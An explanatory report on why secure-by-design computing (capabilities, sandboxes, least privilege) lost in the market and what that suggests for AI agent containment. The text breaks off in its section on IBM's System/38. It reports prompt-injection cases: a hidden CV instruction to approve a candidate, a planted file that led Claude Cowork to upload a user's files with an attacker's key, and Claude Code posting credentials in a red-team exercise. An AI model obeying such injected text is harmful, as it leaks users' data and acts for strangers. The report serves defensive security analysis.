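# Why Secure-by-Design Computing Architectures Keep Losing Markets, and What That Predicts for AI Agent Containment

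## What secure-by-design means and what is being predicted

A computer system is secure by design when its builders make whole classes of attack or error impossible, or limit the damage, instead of patching flaws one at a time after release. Engineers have built secure-by-design processors, operating systems and programming languages since the 1960s, and most of them lost in the market to rivals that restricted programs less. Software companies now face a similar choice about how much to restrict AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a command line or an email account. This history suggests that agents with firm limits will lose to agents without them.

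### One editor, two designs

The central example in Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) is a user editing a document in Microsoft Word. The user double-clicks the file's icon. The operating system turns that choice into the file's pathname, a string of characters, and passes it to Word. Word later passes the string back with a request to open or save the file. The operating system then checks an access control list, a record of which users may do what to the file, finds that this user may write to it, and allows the write.

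Nothing in this sequence ties the write to the user's click. Word can send back any string, and the operating system checks only whether the user has rights over the file it names. So Word can delete every file its user owns, encrypt them all for ransom, or send them to a server abroad. Few people expect Microsoft to do this, but nearly every other program on the machine has the same power, including many whose developers the user could not name.

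In a secure-by-design version of this example, Word starts with no access to files, devices or the network. When the user double-clicks the icon, the operating system opens the file and gives Word a handle to it instead of the pathname. Word can still ruin that document, but it cannot touch any other or send anything over the network. The user makes the same clicks as before and answers no extra questions.

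That handle is a capability, an unforgeable token that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. (This report uses "abilities" for what an AI model can do.) Dennis and Van Horn introduced the idea at MIT in 1966. In their scheme, each running program has a list of capabilities, and each entry holds a reference to a region of memory and the permitted uses (Edge, 2025, *CHERI with a Linux on top*). Anyone can type a pathname, but a program cannot make up a capability. The textbook *Capability-Based Computer Systems* explains that the hardware or the operating system stops the program from altering the bits. A program can hold a capability only if it created the resource, received the capability from another holder, or had it from the start. A holder can also pass on a weaker version, such as one that allows reading but not writing.

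In the ordinary design, Word runs on ambient authority, which a program holds only because of who runs it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, describe this as authority that a program exercises without selecting it, and compare it to doors that have no keys and open for anyone entitled to pass. When a program opens a file on Unix, it presents no credential for that particular file, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under.

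The capability design comes much closer to least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the authority its current task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder made this one of eight principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argued that narrow authority limits the damage from an accident and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

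A sandbox applies the same rule less precisely, by enforcing a boundary around running code that limits the files, networks and devices the code can reach. The *Sandbox* entry in the security glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives the Java applet, a small program that ran inside a web page, as a familiar example. Someone usually sets the boundary before the work begins, so a sandboxed editor might get the whole documents folder, whereas the capability design gives it one document when the user clicks. Code inside the boundary can still have ambient authority.

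Existing versions of Word expect pathnames, so somebody has to rewrite them, and the editor's user never sees that work. Real programs also touch configuration files and other things that no user ever clicks on, and somebody has to decide on those grants too. The objection that an owner can never take a capability back is weaker. Miller and colleagues answer it with a forwarder, an intermediate object that relays requests to the resource. The owner hands out access to the forwarder and can later make it stop relaying, which leaves the holder with a token that no longer does anything.

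### The confused deputy

Ambient authority causes trouble even when no program is malicious. The standard example comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), where Norm Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story". It happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The company's engineers later changed the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in a file in SYSX, so they gave it permission to write to files in that directory, which also held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had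 permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and rejected each one. The compiler could refuse to write into other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write into SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to that directory, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote the output code. It could refuse to write to the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the list of forbidden names would need updating whenever a new one was added. Tymshare did add a system call that let the compiler state whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protecting.

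The compiler was a deputy for two parties and had no way to keep their permissions apart. Under a capability design, the operators give it a capability to the statistics file, and the customer gives it a capability to the output file. The customer has no capability to the billing file, so they can't pass one to the compiler. Hardy added that systems built this way were usually smaller than conventional ones and performed excellently. The article gives no measurements, and Hardy was by then senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind one such system.

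### Agents as deputies

Under the definition NIST (2026) uses, an AI agent system combines at least one generative model with "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. The model calls those tools in a loop. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary. The agent searches the mailbox, retrieves messages and writes a file. The model works out these steps as it goes, partly from what it reads, rather than following a sequence set by a programmer.

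An agent reads some text written by strangers. Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that the agent reads as data but obeys as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate has no authority over the shortlist, but uses the authority of the recruiter's software through the hidden line, much as Tymshare's customer used the compiler's licence.

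Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes an attack that more closely matches Hardy's story. A third party disclosed the attack to the company. It targeted Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the user's real one. A filter allowed network traffic only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. The attacker placed a file in the user's folder containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them with that key. The filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination address, not whose account the request was for. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. The proxy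 ties the address to the account, which is close to what Hardy recommended.

The comparison is imperfect because Tymshare could have fixed its compiler completely, while David C doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model. A model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next, without separating the two. He calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Giving such a model a separate capability for each task would limit what an injected instruction could reach. But if the model legitimately holds one capability to read private mail and another to send messages, an injected instruction can still cause it to use them together. He advises putting conventional, non-AI limits on what the system can do, and keeping models out of jobs where the remaining risk is intolerable.

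### Containment, training and monitoring

Containment means limiting what an agent can do, with the limits enforced outside the model. Training changes the model itself, and so what it tends to do. Monitoring doesn't limit what the agent can do, but relies on a person or another program to notice bad actions, either beforehand, as when a user must approve each command, or afterwards in a log.

An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why the difference matters. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's programming agent, ordinary-looking instructions that included reading the employee's cloud credentials and posting them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Training and automatic classifiers gave little protection because both rely on judging the user's intent, and the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic's engineers concluded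 that only containment would have worked, either by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or by blocking the outgoing request whatever its apparent purpose. Their reasoning does not depend on how often such attacks succeed in general, which one exercise with one prompt does little to establish.

A particular difficulty of containment is knowing where to set the limits. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a website where programmers track their work. Least privilege would let the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by now it has read text that strangers may have written. If the issue depends on another one, a helpful agent would read that as well. The developer of a phone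 app can list the permissions it needs in advance because the app does a fixed set of things. Nobody can write such a list for an agent until the user has stated the task, and often not a complete one even then, so any permission withheld for safety may turn out to be necessary.

### What counts as losing a market

"Secure designs lose" can describe at least four different outcomes.

A design may never go on sale. For example, Cambridge University's CAP computer, a capability machine of the 1970s, was a research project, so buyers had no chance to reject it. The equivalent for AI agents would be a containment scheme that works in a published paper but that no company builds into a product.

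A design may reach customers and then disappear. KeyKOS, the operating system from Hardy's company, ran for years at some commercial sites before it left the market. A vendor could likewise offer a tightly restricted agent and drop it when customers chose other products.

A protection may also ship and go unused. This could happen with CHERI, a current project to add capabilities to ordinary processors. Edge notes that existing programs still run on a CHERI chip but get no benefit from its protections until someone adapts the programs. This kind of failure would not show up in sales figures. For agents, it would mean a sandbox that comes with the product but that users leave switched off.

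Finally, a popular system may adopt a weakened form of a secure design. Unix programs refer to open files through descriptors, which one program can pass to another. Miller and colleagues judge these nearly equivalent to capabilities, although ordinary access lists govern the channel for passing them. "POSIX capabilities" keep less of the idea. They divide the administrator's power into a fixed set of flags, one of which allows a program to change the ownership of any file on the machine. An AI agent's sandbox would be similarly weakened if it gave the agent access to the user's whole home folder and the entire internet.

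Absorption is the hardest outcome to score because it may partly succeed at reducing disasters even though capability machines themselves lost. The definition of secure by design used here does not require capabilities, so a conventional system that actually confines a class of attack counts as a win for restriction.

### The argument

Stated in full, the prediction has three premises:

1. Certain pressures defeated secure designs in the past.
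2. The same pressures act on the containment of AI agents.
3. Nothing new offsets them.

If all three hold, contained agents will lose in one or more of the four ways.

The claim about the past is causal, so a list of failed products cannot establish it. Possible causes include the cost of porting software, lost speed, network effects (a product gains value as more people use it or write software for it) and externalities (the harm from a breach falls partly on people who had no say in the purchase). For each failure, another possible explanation is that the particular product was bad. Intel's iAPX 432, a capability processor, ended up in niche uses, and Edge attributes its poor performance mainly to the extra steps it needed to reach memory. This is evidence of a general pressure if all such machines had to be slow, but if Intel's engineers could have avoided the slowness, we can learn little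 from it about other companies' products.

Applying the argument to agents requires more than a resemblance, and Anthropic's engineers provide some first-hand evidence. They write that by May 2026 the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier. They argue that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, companies lose more by not deploying them, until adoption becomes the better choice, provided that someone can make the products safe. This pushes companies to grant wider access. Whether it also pushes them away from containment depends on how much useful work a boundary prevents, which experiments can measure.

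The premise that nothing new offsets the pressures would fail if a single strong enough counterweight appeared, such as accidents, laws or demanding customers. David C describes a precedent from web security called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form on a website and the database runs them. Security researchers first described the attack in the 1990s. Many sites were later built around SQL databases with few precautions, and attacks peaked around 2010. A decade of breaches then led to better defaults, chiefly a way of writing queries that keeps data and commands apart, and the flaw is now rare. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same course, and that it may have no equivalent cure. A forecast made in 2005 that web developers would not adopt the safe method would have looked right for years and then turned out wrong, so a prediction that agent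 containment will lose also needs a date.

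## Economic theory of why restriction is underbought

The history of secure designs can help predict what happens with AI agents only if the pressures that defeated those designs are specific enough to look for elsewhere. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, collected most of the candidate pressures in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) and argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad engineering. These pressures often act together, but they have different causes, and a remedy for one may not address another.

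### Losses that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction that produced it. When a household burns coal, for example, some of the smoke reaches its neighbours. Insecure computers can also harm people other than their owners. Around 2000, attackers were taking over large numbers of them to flood websites with traffic. Anderson, following the economist Hal Varian, observed that a user might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect their own computer but would hardly spend $1 to stop it attacking Amazon.

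A company deciding how much to spend on security may have no financial reason to count all the losses a breach would cause others. *Security Economics* (Moore, 2024) gives the example of Equifax, an American credit bureau that exposed the credit reports of 143 million people in 2017. Much of the harm fell on those people, on lenders who faced more fraud, and on the US government, because the reports covered employees with security clearances.

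If this mechanism is at work, buyers will pay for a restriction up to the value of the losses it saves them and ignore the losses it saves others. A sandbox that stops an AI agent from deleting its owner's files should sell better than one that stops the agent from attacking strangers, even if attacks on strangers do more damage. Anderson's evidence includes a comparison of American banks, which had to refund a disputed cash-machine withdrawal unless they could prove the customer wrong, with British banks, which could usually refuse. The American banks spent less on security and suffered less fraud. Banks in the two countries differed in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

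The benefits of a security measure can also depend on whether others adopt it. Moore and Anderson (2012), in *Internet Security*, contrast two groups of internet protocols. DNSSEC adds signatures to the lookups that turn a website's name into an address, and S-BGP secures the messages that networks use to route traffic. Neither helps much until many others use it, so nobody wants to go first, and both stalled. SSH, which encrypts remote logins, spread widely because a firm that installed it benefited immediately. Agent containment mostly resembles SSH, because a company that sandboxes its own agents protects its own files whether or not its competitors do the same.

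### Buyers who cannot check

In a lemons market, buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, so the bad ones drive out the good. The economist George Akerlof described this in 1970, and Anderson retells it with figures. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer with an even chance of getting either would offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on offer. Buyers notice, and the price falls to $1,000. No good cars are sold, although people would have paid $3,000 for one they could recognise.

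Software buyers are in much the same position. They can't verify a vendor's claim that a product is secure, so they won't pay extra for security. Moore adds that developers then put their effort into things buyers can judge, such as the price and the user interface. Anderson and Moore point out in *Information Security Economics* that the problem can be worse than in the car market, because a software vendor may not know how secure its own product is, in which case even an honest vendor has nothing reliable to tell the buyer.

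The usual remedy is independent evaluation, but its reliability depends a lot on who pays for it. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme for rating secure computers, the government both evaluated products and relied on the results. Later European and international schemes let vendors choose and pay the evaluator, which gave them a reason to look for whoever would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputes over products evaluated under the international scheme, the Common Criteria, and found its approach unsatisfactory in all of them. His experience doesn't show how often the scheme worked, because disputes are where failures are likely to appear.

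Secure-by-design products should suffer less from this problem than products that merely promise good engineering, because a buyer can test whether a sandboxed program can open a file outside its folder but has no way to count undiscovered bugs. Checking whether a skilled attacker could find a way out of the sandbox is much harder. Vendors are therefore likely to offer restrictions that customers can see working and to spend too little on making them hard to break.

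### Network effects and lock-in

Network effects reinforce themselves. Once developers believed that the PC would outsell the Mac, Anderson writes, they wrote for the PC first. The extra software attracted more buyers, who attracted more developers. Software also costs a great deal to write and almost nothing to copy, which favours the firm with the most customers to share the cost.

Lock-in is the cost to a customer of switching to another product. *Economics*, a chapter in Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, gives the example of a firm with 100 employees, each using a $150 copy of Microsoft Office. The firm could save $15,000 by switching to a free alternative. It will switch if installing the new program, converting files and retraining staff would cost less than that. Otherwise it will stay, and Microsoft can raise its price. By this reasoning, which comes from the economists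 Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, a software company's value equals its customers' total switching costs.

For someone selling a secure operating system, the largest part of that sum is often the porting cost, the work needed to make existing software run on the new system. Customers might stay where they are even if the new system were free and plainly safer. Lock-in would also defeat a faster or prettier rival, and it would protect a restricted system that had reached the market first. So lock-in predicts trouble for secure designs that arrive late and cannot run existing software, but not for secure designs in general.

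### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a restricted operating system costs each buyer an extra $3 a year in price and inconvenience and prevents $8 a year in losses, only $2 of which would fall on the buyer. The buyer keeps the unrestricted system because switching would cost $3 to save $2, even though it would leave the buyer and everyone else $5 better off in total. If a new rule makes the buyer bear all $8 of the losses, switching saves the buyer a net $5, so the buyer switches.

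Suppose the unrestricted incumbent also has more applications, an advantage worth 6 a year to the buyer. Even a buyer who bears every loss then gets 8 − 3 − 6 = −1 from switching, and so stays with the incumbent.

| Buyer's yearly gain from the restricted system | Equal applications | Incumbent's applications worth 6 more |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer bears 2 of the losses | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 3 − 6 = −7 |
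| Buyer bears all 8 | 8 − 3 = 5 | 8 − 3 − 6 = −1 |

The buyer switches in only one of the four cases. A liability rule that puts every loss on the buyer improves the result from −7 to −1, and so does a programme that ports every missing application. Neither is enough alone, because externality and lock-in are separate causes and need separate remedies. The remedies don't have to be complete, though. If the buyer bears the full loss of 8, the buyer switches once the application advantage falls below 5.

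The buyer who refuses at −1 is choosing sensibly, because the missing applications are worth more than the safety. If every buyer switched, developers would follow, the gap in applications would close, and each buyer would end up 5 better off, but no single buyer can bring that about.

The same calculation covers the lemons problem. Suppose the buyer bears all 8 and the applications are equal, but only one in four products sold as restricted actually works. The expected saving falls to 2, less than the cost of 3, so the buyer again declines.

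### Why platform owners court developers

Anderson's most distinctive claim is that mandatory security "would subtract value" for a platform vendor, because it makes more work for the application developers the vendor most needs to attract. Their programs have to request authority that they used to have automatically, and cope when the system refuses. He also considers it rational for a vendor to ship a product on Tuesday and get it right by version 3 in a market where the winner may take nearly everything.

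Anderson and Moore predict from this that a vendor will offer little protection while it is fighting for dominance and add more once it has won. They expect the later protection to serve the vendor as well, since the vendor can design it to make leaving harder for customers. *Economics* describes the customer's experience as "poor security, then security for someone else". Adding security is also harder by then. Moore notes that Microsoft invested heavily in security for Windows Vista only after it dominated the market, and that Vista came out late and over budget.

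A vendor that needs some security early on can choose a kind that burdens users instead of developers. *Economics* gives the example of web encryption, which left users to decide whether to trust a website's certificate. Few could do so, which opened the way to many fake sites. Banks would not have accepted the cost of the alternative, which was to issue a certificate to every customer who wanted to shop online. Similarly, when an AI agent asks its user to approve each command, application developers have nothing to rewrite, but the user has to judge each command.

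Anderson did not think that later patching could make up for a weak start. He imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to show up on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender with 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but that is only 1% of the total, so the defender has almost certainly missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson's own text gives 100,000 and 10%, which doesn't follow from his figures. The corrected numbers strengthen his point.)

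One solution is to make the security-critical part of the system so small that engineers can find all its bugs. Anderson expected no mass-market vendor to do this soon, because it would make applications harder to write. Another is to remove a large class of bugs with a single fix. He suggested a new compiler that prevents stack overflows, a common error in which a program writes past the end of its memory space. If such a compiler works on existing source code, developers have little to do. Both approaches are secure by design in the sense used here, but under the theory the compiler has a far better chance in the market.

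Developers weigh restrictions against everything else a platform offers, so a platform with enough paying customers could impose rules on developers without losing them, even if they dislike the rules. Under Anderson's argument, a vendor with nothing to offer in return could not.

### Uses nobody foresaw

Platform generality is the range of uses, including unforeseen ones, that a platform permits without its owner's help. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, explain why it can be so valuable. A general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine or the semiconductor, pays off largely through inventions that other industries build on it. Improving the technology makes those inventions more worthwhile, and the inventions increase demand for further improvements. But neither the technology's makers nor the industries that use it collect all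 the gains they create for the other. If the two sides deal with each other only through ordinary sales, both innovate "too little, too late". Progress can slow further because each side has difficulty forecasting what the other will develop.

Anyone who restricts a platform faces the same forecasting problem that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described, though they were not writing about security. The owner has to decide what programs may do before anyone knows what programs people will write. A developer whose idea needs a forbidden action must persuade the owner to change the rules for a product that has no customers yet. *Economics* gives the example of the IBM PC, which IBM designed to run spreadsheets. If IBM had locked the machine down to that one job, it would have lost an enormous opportunity.

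The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls systems like the PC and the internet "generative" because they allow large and varied groups of people to create things the systems' makers never planned. But a machine that runs useful programs from strangers will also run their viruses, and Zittrain feared that users would tire of viruses and retreat to locked-down devices. Generality is therefore an advantage only as long as users value new programs more than they fear harmful ones.

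The argument is strongest against a fixed list of permitted actions. In the capability version of Word described earlier, nobody had to predict which document the user would want, because the click that opened the document also granted access to it. A program that nobody foresaw can also work under that scheme, if the user's choices along the way can meet its needs. An AI agent's tasks are unknown until the user states them, so limits fixed in advance should do badly and permissions granted for each task should do better.

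Uncertainty about attacks also gives buyers a reason to wait. Moore and Anderson describe a model by Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore in which one firm faces several possible attacks and bears all the losses itself, so there is no externality. Attackers use the cheapest attack for as long as it is profitable. The firm knows what each defence costs but is unsure which attack will be cheapest. If it can add defences later, it may do best to protect little at first, then defend against the attacks that occur. Moore and Anderson conclude that this uncertainty can explain low security spending just as well as externalities can.

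Waiting makes sense only if the firm can survive the first attack. The model therefore suggests that firms will respond to frequent small losses by patching, and that they have more reason to buy restriction in advance when a single failure could ruin them.

### Formal models of platform competition

Anderson's argument is verbal and concentrates on markets with one dominant firm. Daniel Arce, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas, asked whether security could allow two platforms to survive where network effects would otherwise leave one. The model in *Cybersecurity and Platform Competition* (2019) has two platforms and a fixed number of users, each of whom picks one. A platform is worth *U* to a user when it works normally and a smaller amount, *L*, after a successful attack. If its defences hold with probability *p*, its expected value to the user is *pU* + (1 − *p*)*L*. Both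 platforms become more valuable as they gain users. A higher level of security costs a platform more, but extending it to another user costs nothing extra.

Both platforms survive if no user would gain by switching, neither platform could raise its profit by changing its security to attract one more user, and neither loses money. Arce derives the levels of security that satisfy all three conditions. With no security, the model produces a monopoly.

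Better security can help a smaller platform keep its users, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the larger platform is worth 10 to users normally and 2 after an attack, because an attack on something so widely used harms everyone at once. If its defences hold 90% of the time, its expected value is 9.2. A smaller rival is worth 9.5 normally and 5 after an attack. It keeps its users if its defences hold at least 94% of the time and it can pay for that level of security out of its profits. Arce suggests that Apple and Linux had to compete with Windows on security for this reason, and that Linux could go further because it did not need to make a profit.

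This qualifies the idea that network effects always defeat the safer product. But in Arce's model, the platform buys security with money. Arce concentrates on users and includes the number of applications in the platform's value, which security doesn't change. The model therefore omits the burden on developers that Anderson thought so important. If restricting programs drove away enough of the smaller rival's applications to lower its value from 9.5 to 9, even perfect defences would not keep its users, since 9 is less than 9.2.

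*Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026) adds attackers who choose their targets. Two platforms each decide how intensively to defend themselves. Users choose between them and receive a benefit equal to their platform's market share, or zero if attackers breach it. Attackers divide their effort according to what they expect to gain. Arce works out whether a change by one party strengthens or weakens another's incentive to act, but does not solve for a final outcome.

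Better defence raises a platform's market share and, at any given share, deters attackers. A larger share could then attract attackers, because there is more to gain, or deter them, because a bigger platform has more reason to defend itself. The mathematics does not determine which, so Arce turns to empirical studies, which find that large or prominent targets suffer more attacks. Arce found no evidence to the contrary. More security can therefore bring in the users who make a platform worth attacking. Some small products with a reputation for safety may be safe mainly because few attackers have targeted them.

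In the 2026 paper, Arce also finds that the two platforms' defences rise together, and concludes that the market will not split into a secure platform and an insecure one. The result is weaker than it sounds because it is based on how much one platform must improve, after its rival has improved, for users to remain indifferent between them, which can be very little. If the larger platform has 80% of the users and draws 80% of the attackers, Arce's formula requires it to raise its defences by only about one-sixteenth as much as its rival did. A dominant vendor could follow its rival's improvements and remain far behind, much as Anderson would expect.

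Arce then applies the model to AI, which makes both attack and defence cheaper. Each side has a reason to do more, and the model cannot determine the direct effect on users' choice of platform. The model treats security as effort spent on detection and response and, like the earlier model, leaves out developers who must rewrite their programs. Neither paper tests what happens when security takes the form of restriction.

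### Does underbuying mean the market has failed?

Many writers on security economics treat these mechanisms as market failures that justify government action. Eli Dourado's *Is there a cybersecurity market failure?* disputes this, arguing that an externality does not automatically produce a market failure. In the worked example, if the buyer bore 4 of the 8 in losses instead of 2, the buyer would willingly pay 3 for the restriction, and other people would receive 4 worth of protection free. The externality would still exist, but a government would have nothing to correct. Dourado also draws on Ronald Coase's work on private bargaining and Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that manage shared resources through their own rules.

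Economists in the tradition of Friedrich Hayek and Israel Kirzner would judge a market by how quickly firms correct a problem, not by its condition at one moment, because unmet demand for security gives firms a chance to profit. They add that perfect security is impossible and that customers also want speed and new features. Light protection may be sensible for a music account but reckless for a bank account. Payment-card companies, which had a lot to lose from fraud, wrote common security rules for merchants who handle card data. Microsoft changed its approach to security in the early 2000s after customers complained, and *Economics* reports that exploitable flaws in later versions of Windows were fewer and shorter-lived.

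These improvements also fit Anderson's account, because he expected a dominant vendor to improve its security eventually. The two camps mainly disagree about whether the delay was a failure or a reasonable response to what customers wanted at the time. Most of the successes are also in patching, authentication and fraud detection, which leave programs with as much authority as before. They show that firms respond to losses, but not that they do so by restricting software.

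If the dissent is right, buyers may have rejected a secure product because they reasonably valued its rival's features more, and a government that forced it on them would have made them worse off. Such a rejection is still evidence about what will happen to agent containment, since buyers of agents could make the same judgement.

Neither camp has much data to support it. An article in Lawfare describes the literature on cyber market failures as mostly anecdotes and examples. It quotes Harry Coker, then the US national cyber director, complaining that little is known about the gap between the risks a business would reduce for its own sake and those society would want it to reduce. In the worked example, that gap is 6, the share of the losses that falls on other people. Nobody has a good estimate of the real figure.

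### Predictions to test against the cases

The mechanisms make different predictions, so the case histories can help to separate them.

1. Buyers adopt restrictions that protect their own property and neglect those that mainly protect strangers, unless someone makes them pay for the strangers' losses.
2. A restriction that customers can test for themselves sells better than an equally strong one that they must take on trust.
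3. Secure systems that run existing software unchanged last longer than those that require a rewrite. If both kinds failed equally often, porting cost could not be the main explanation.
4. Vendors competing for dominance restrict developers lightly and tighten the rules after they win. A platform that was strict from the start and won anyway would count against this, unless it gave developers something valuable in exchange.
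5. When a vendor does add protection early, the work falls on users more than on developers.
6. Fixed limits survive in products with a narrow and familiar set of uses. In general-purpose products, owners loosen them or customers go elsewhere.
7. Firms buy restriction in advance against losses they could not survive, and rely on patching for the rest.

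## The capability machines of the 1970s and 1980s

Slowness may be only part of the reason capability machines failed. A computer that checks every use of memory against a set of permissions does extra work, and buyers prefer fast computers. But the projects also suffered from unfinished software, poor compilers and inexperienced managers, and IBM turned one of the machines into a product line that sold well. Henry Levy's *Capability-Based Computer Systems* (1984) describes most of the machines in enough detail to help separate these causes.

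### The Plessey System 250

Plessey, a British company, built the first working capability computer and was the first to sell one. According to Levy's chapter *The Plessey System 250*, Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge University learned about capabilities on visits to Chicago and described them in a book on timesharing. He sent a draft of the book to Jack Cotton at Plessey, who added the idea to a machine the company was already planning.

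The 250 divided its memory into segments, each of which held either data or capabilities. To use a segment, a program first loaded a capability for it into one of eight registers, which are small, fast stores inside the processor. The hardware then checked every access against the segment's size and the rights in the capability. Instructions for changing ordinary data did not work on capability segments, so programs could not forge capabilities. The operating system followed the same rules and had no privileged mode to bypass them.

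Plessey intended the machine to control telephone exchanges and wanted it to average 50 years between failures. Engineers would have to repair and upgrade an exchange while it was in use, so the design let up to eight processors share memory and take over one another's work. A faulty processor could therefore corrupt what another was doing. Capabilities confined each processor to the memory segments its current program needed, and often exposed an error as soon as the program tried to reach outside those segments.

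The designers cared most about faults, and they gave up some security where it would have slowed the machine. When one procedure (a self-contained piece of a program) called another, five of the capability registers kept their contents, so the second procedure could use any capabilities the first had left in them. Programmers who worried about this had to clear the registers themselves.

British military communications systems were still using the 250 when Levy wrote. He thought any success it had probably came from its narrow role, which kept the design simple. It is less clear how many Plessey sold and why the line ended. The case fits the predictions from economic theory that buyers will pay to protect their own property and that fixed limits can survive in products with few, familiar uses. A telephone company would suffer directly if its exchange failed, and it had no need to run programs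 written by strangers. But the 250 is weak evidence about the demand for security, because its buyers were paying for reliability.

### The Cambridge CAP computer

Wilkes and his colleague Roger Needham began their own capability machine at Cambridge in 1970 and had it running by 1976. As Levy explains in *The Cambridge CAP Computer*, its programs formed a hierarchy. Each program could start others beneath it and decide what they could access, and every capability it held pointed to one held by the program above it. A program could pass on only the access it had, and it needed no special privilege to do so.

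The drawback was that the hardware had to look up four other items before an ordinary user's program could read a single word from memory. CAP kept the results of recent lookups in 64 registers so it did not have to repeat them every time.

CAP never went on sale, but Cambridge used it for years as a working computer, with its own operating system and compilers. Its designers came to think they had greatly overemphasised the hierarchy. They used only two levels of it, but the complicated addressing remained. Andrew Herbert later corrected some of the problems by writing new capability software for the same hardware, which suggests that the problems came more from CAP's particular design than from capabilities in general.

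CAP is also an early example of programmers avoiding a protection because of its overhead. A natural use of CAP's "protected procedures" was to guard individual objects, such as message queues, but the system had to create a new instance of the procedure for each object. This took so much time and space that the operating system's developers, who had built the mechanism themselves, seldom did it. They instead used a kind of capability that needed less of both but relied partly on convention.

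### The Cal operating system

The builders of Cal, an earlier operating system at the University of California at Berkeley, did have customers in mind. The university's computer centre paid for the system, which was meant for general use. *Reflections on an Operating System Design*, by two of its builders, Lampson and Sturgis (1976), is an unusually frank account of why Cal failed.

Cal ran on a Control Data 6400, an ordinary commercial computer with no hardware support for capabilities. The kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, kept each program's capabilities in a list that the program could not alter directly, and the program referred to an object by the position of its capability in the list. Design began in June 1968, when the team thought the hardware could serve 200 people doing simple work at once. By the time the money ran out in November 1971, Cal could support about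 15 users. It was not efficient or usable enough for the computer centre to put it into service.

Lampson and Sturgis give three reasons. Cal contained many untested ideas, and the team had no time to rebuild the troublesome parts. Inexperienced managers let people do interesting work when other work was essential, and often pressed on with a design after finding major flaws in it. The team also mistook a kernel for a complete operating system, and therefore badly underestimated the work needed to make Cal usable by ordinary programmers. Only one of the dozen or so people involved, a part-time adviser, had helped develop an operating system before.

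Incompatibility was not among the reasons Cal failed. In about three person-months, the team wrote a simulator for Scope, the manufacturer's own operating system, and ran a large variety of existing programs on it unchanged. Those programs made no direct use of Cal's new features, but their owners could have switched without rewriting them. So a secure system can fail even when its developers have removed much of the porting work.

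The builders judged capabilities "very successful", apart from the difficulty of storing them on disk. That exception may have mattered more than they implied. The kernel could not safely accept a capability that other software had written to disk and read back, because that software could have changed it. Many kinds of object therefore had to stay in a scarce type of fast memory, where they took up more room than the team had expected. A shortage of this memory limited Cal to about 15 users. Lampson and Sturgis later worked out a solution, but not in time for Cal.

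Going through the kernel also took time. When a program simply read a file from disk at full speed, a few common kernel operations took up about half of its running time. The authors believed that treating these operations as special cases could have roughly halved the time they took, but that only hardware support of the kind Plessey had built would really solve the problem.

Cal also had delays unrelated to protection. The team wanted to charge each user for exactly the resources they used, so Cal normally cleared data from fast memory as soon as the user had finished with it. As a result, it had to fetch popular files from disk repeatedly.

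### IBM's System/38 and the AS/400

IBM built capabilities into the System/38, a computer for ordinary businesses that it announced in 1978 and delivered in 1980. According to *The IBM System/38*, also by Levy, programs could store capabilities, which IBM called pointers, among their ordinary data. Each 32-bit word of memory had an extra bit, or tag, that programs could not see. A pointer took up four words, and the hardware accepted it only if all four tags were on. If an ordinary instruction changed any of those words, the machine turned off that word's tag and the pointer stopped working. CHERI, the modern revival of capability hardware, also relies on hidden tags.

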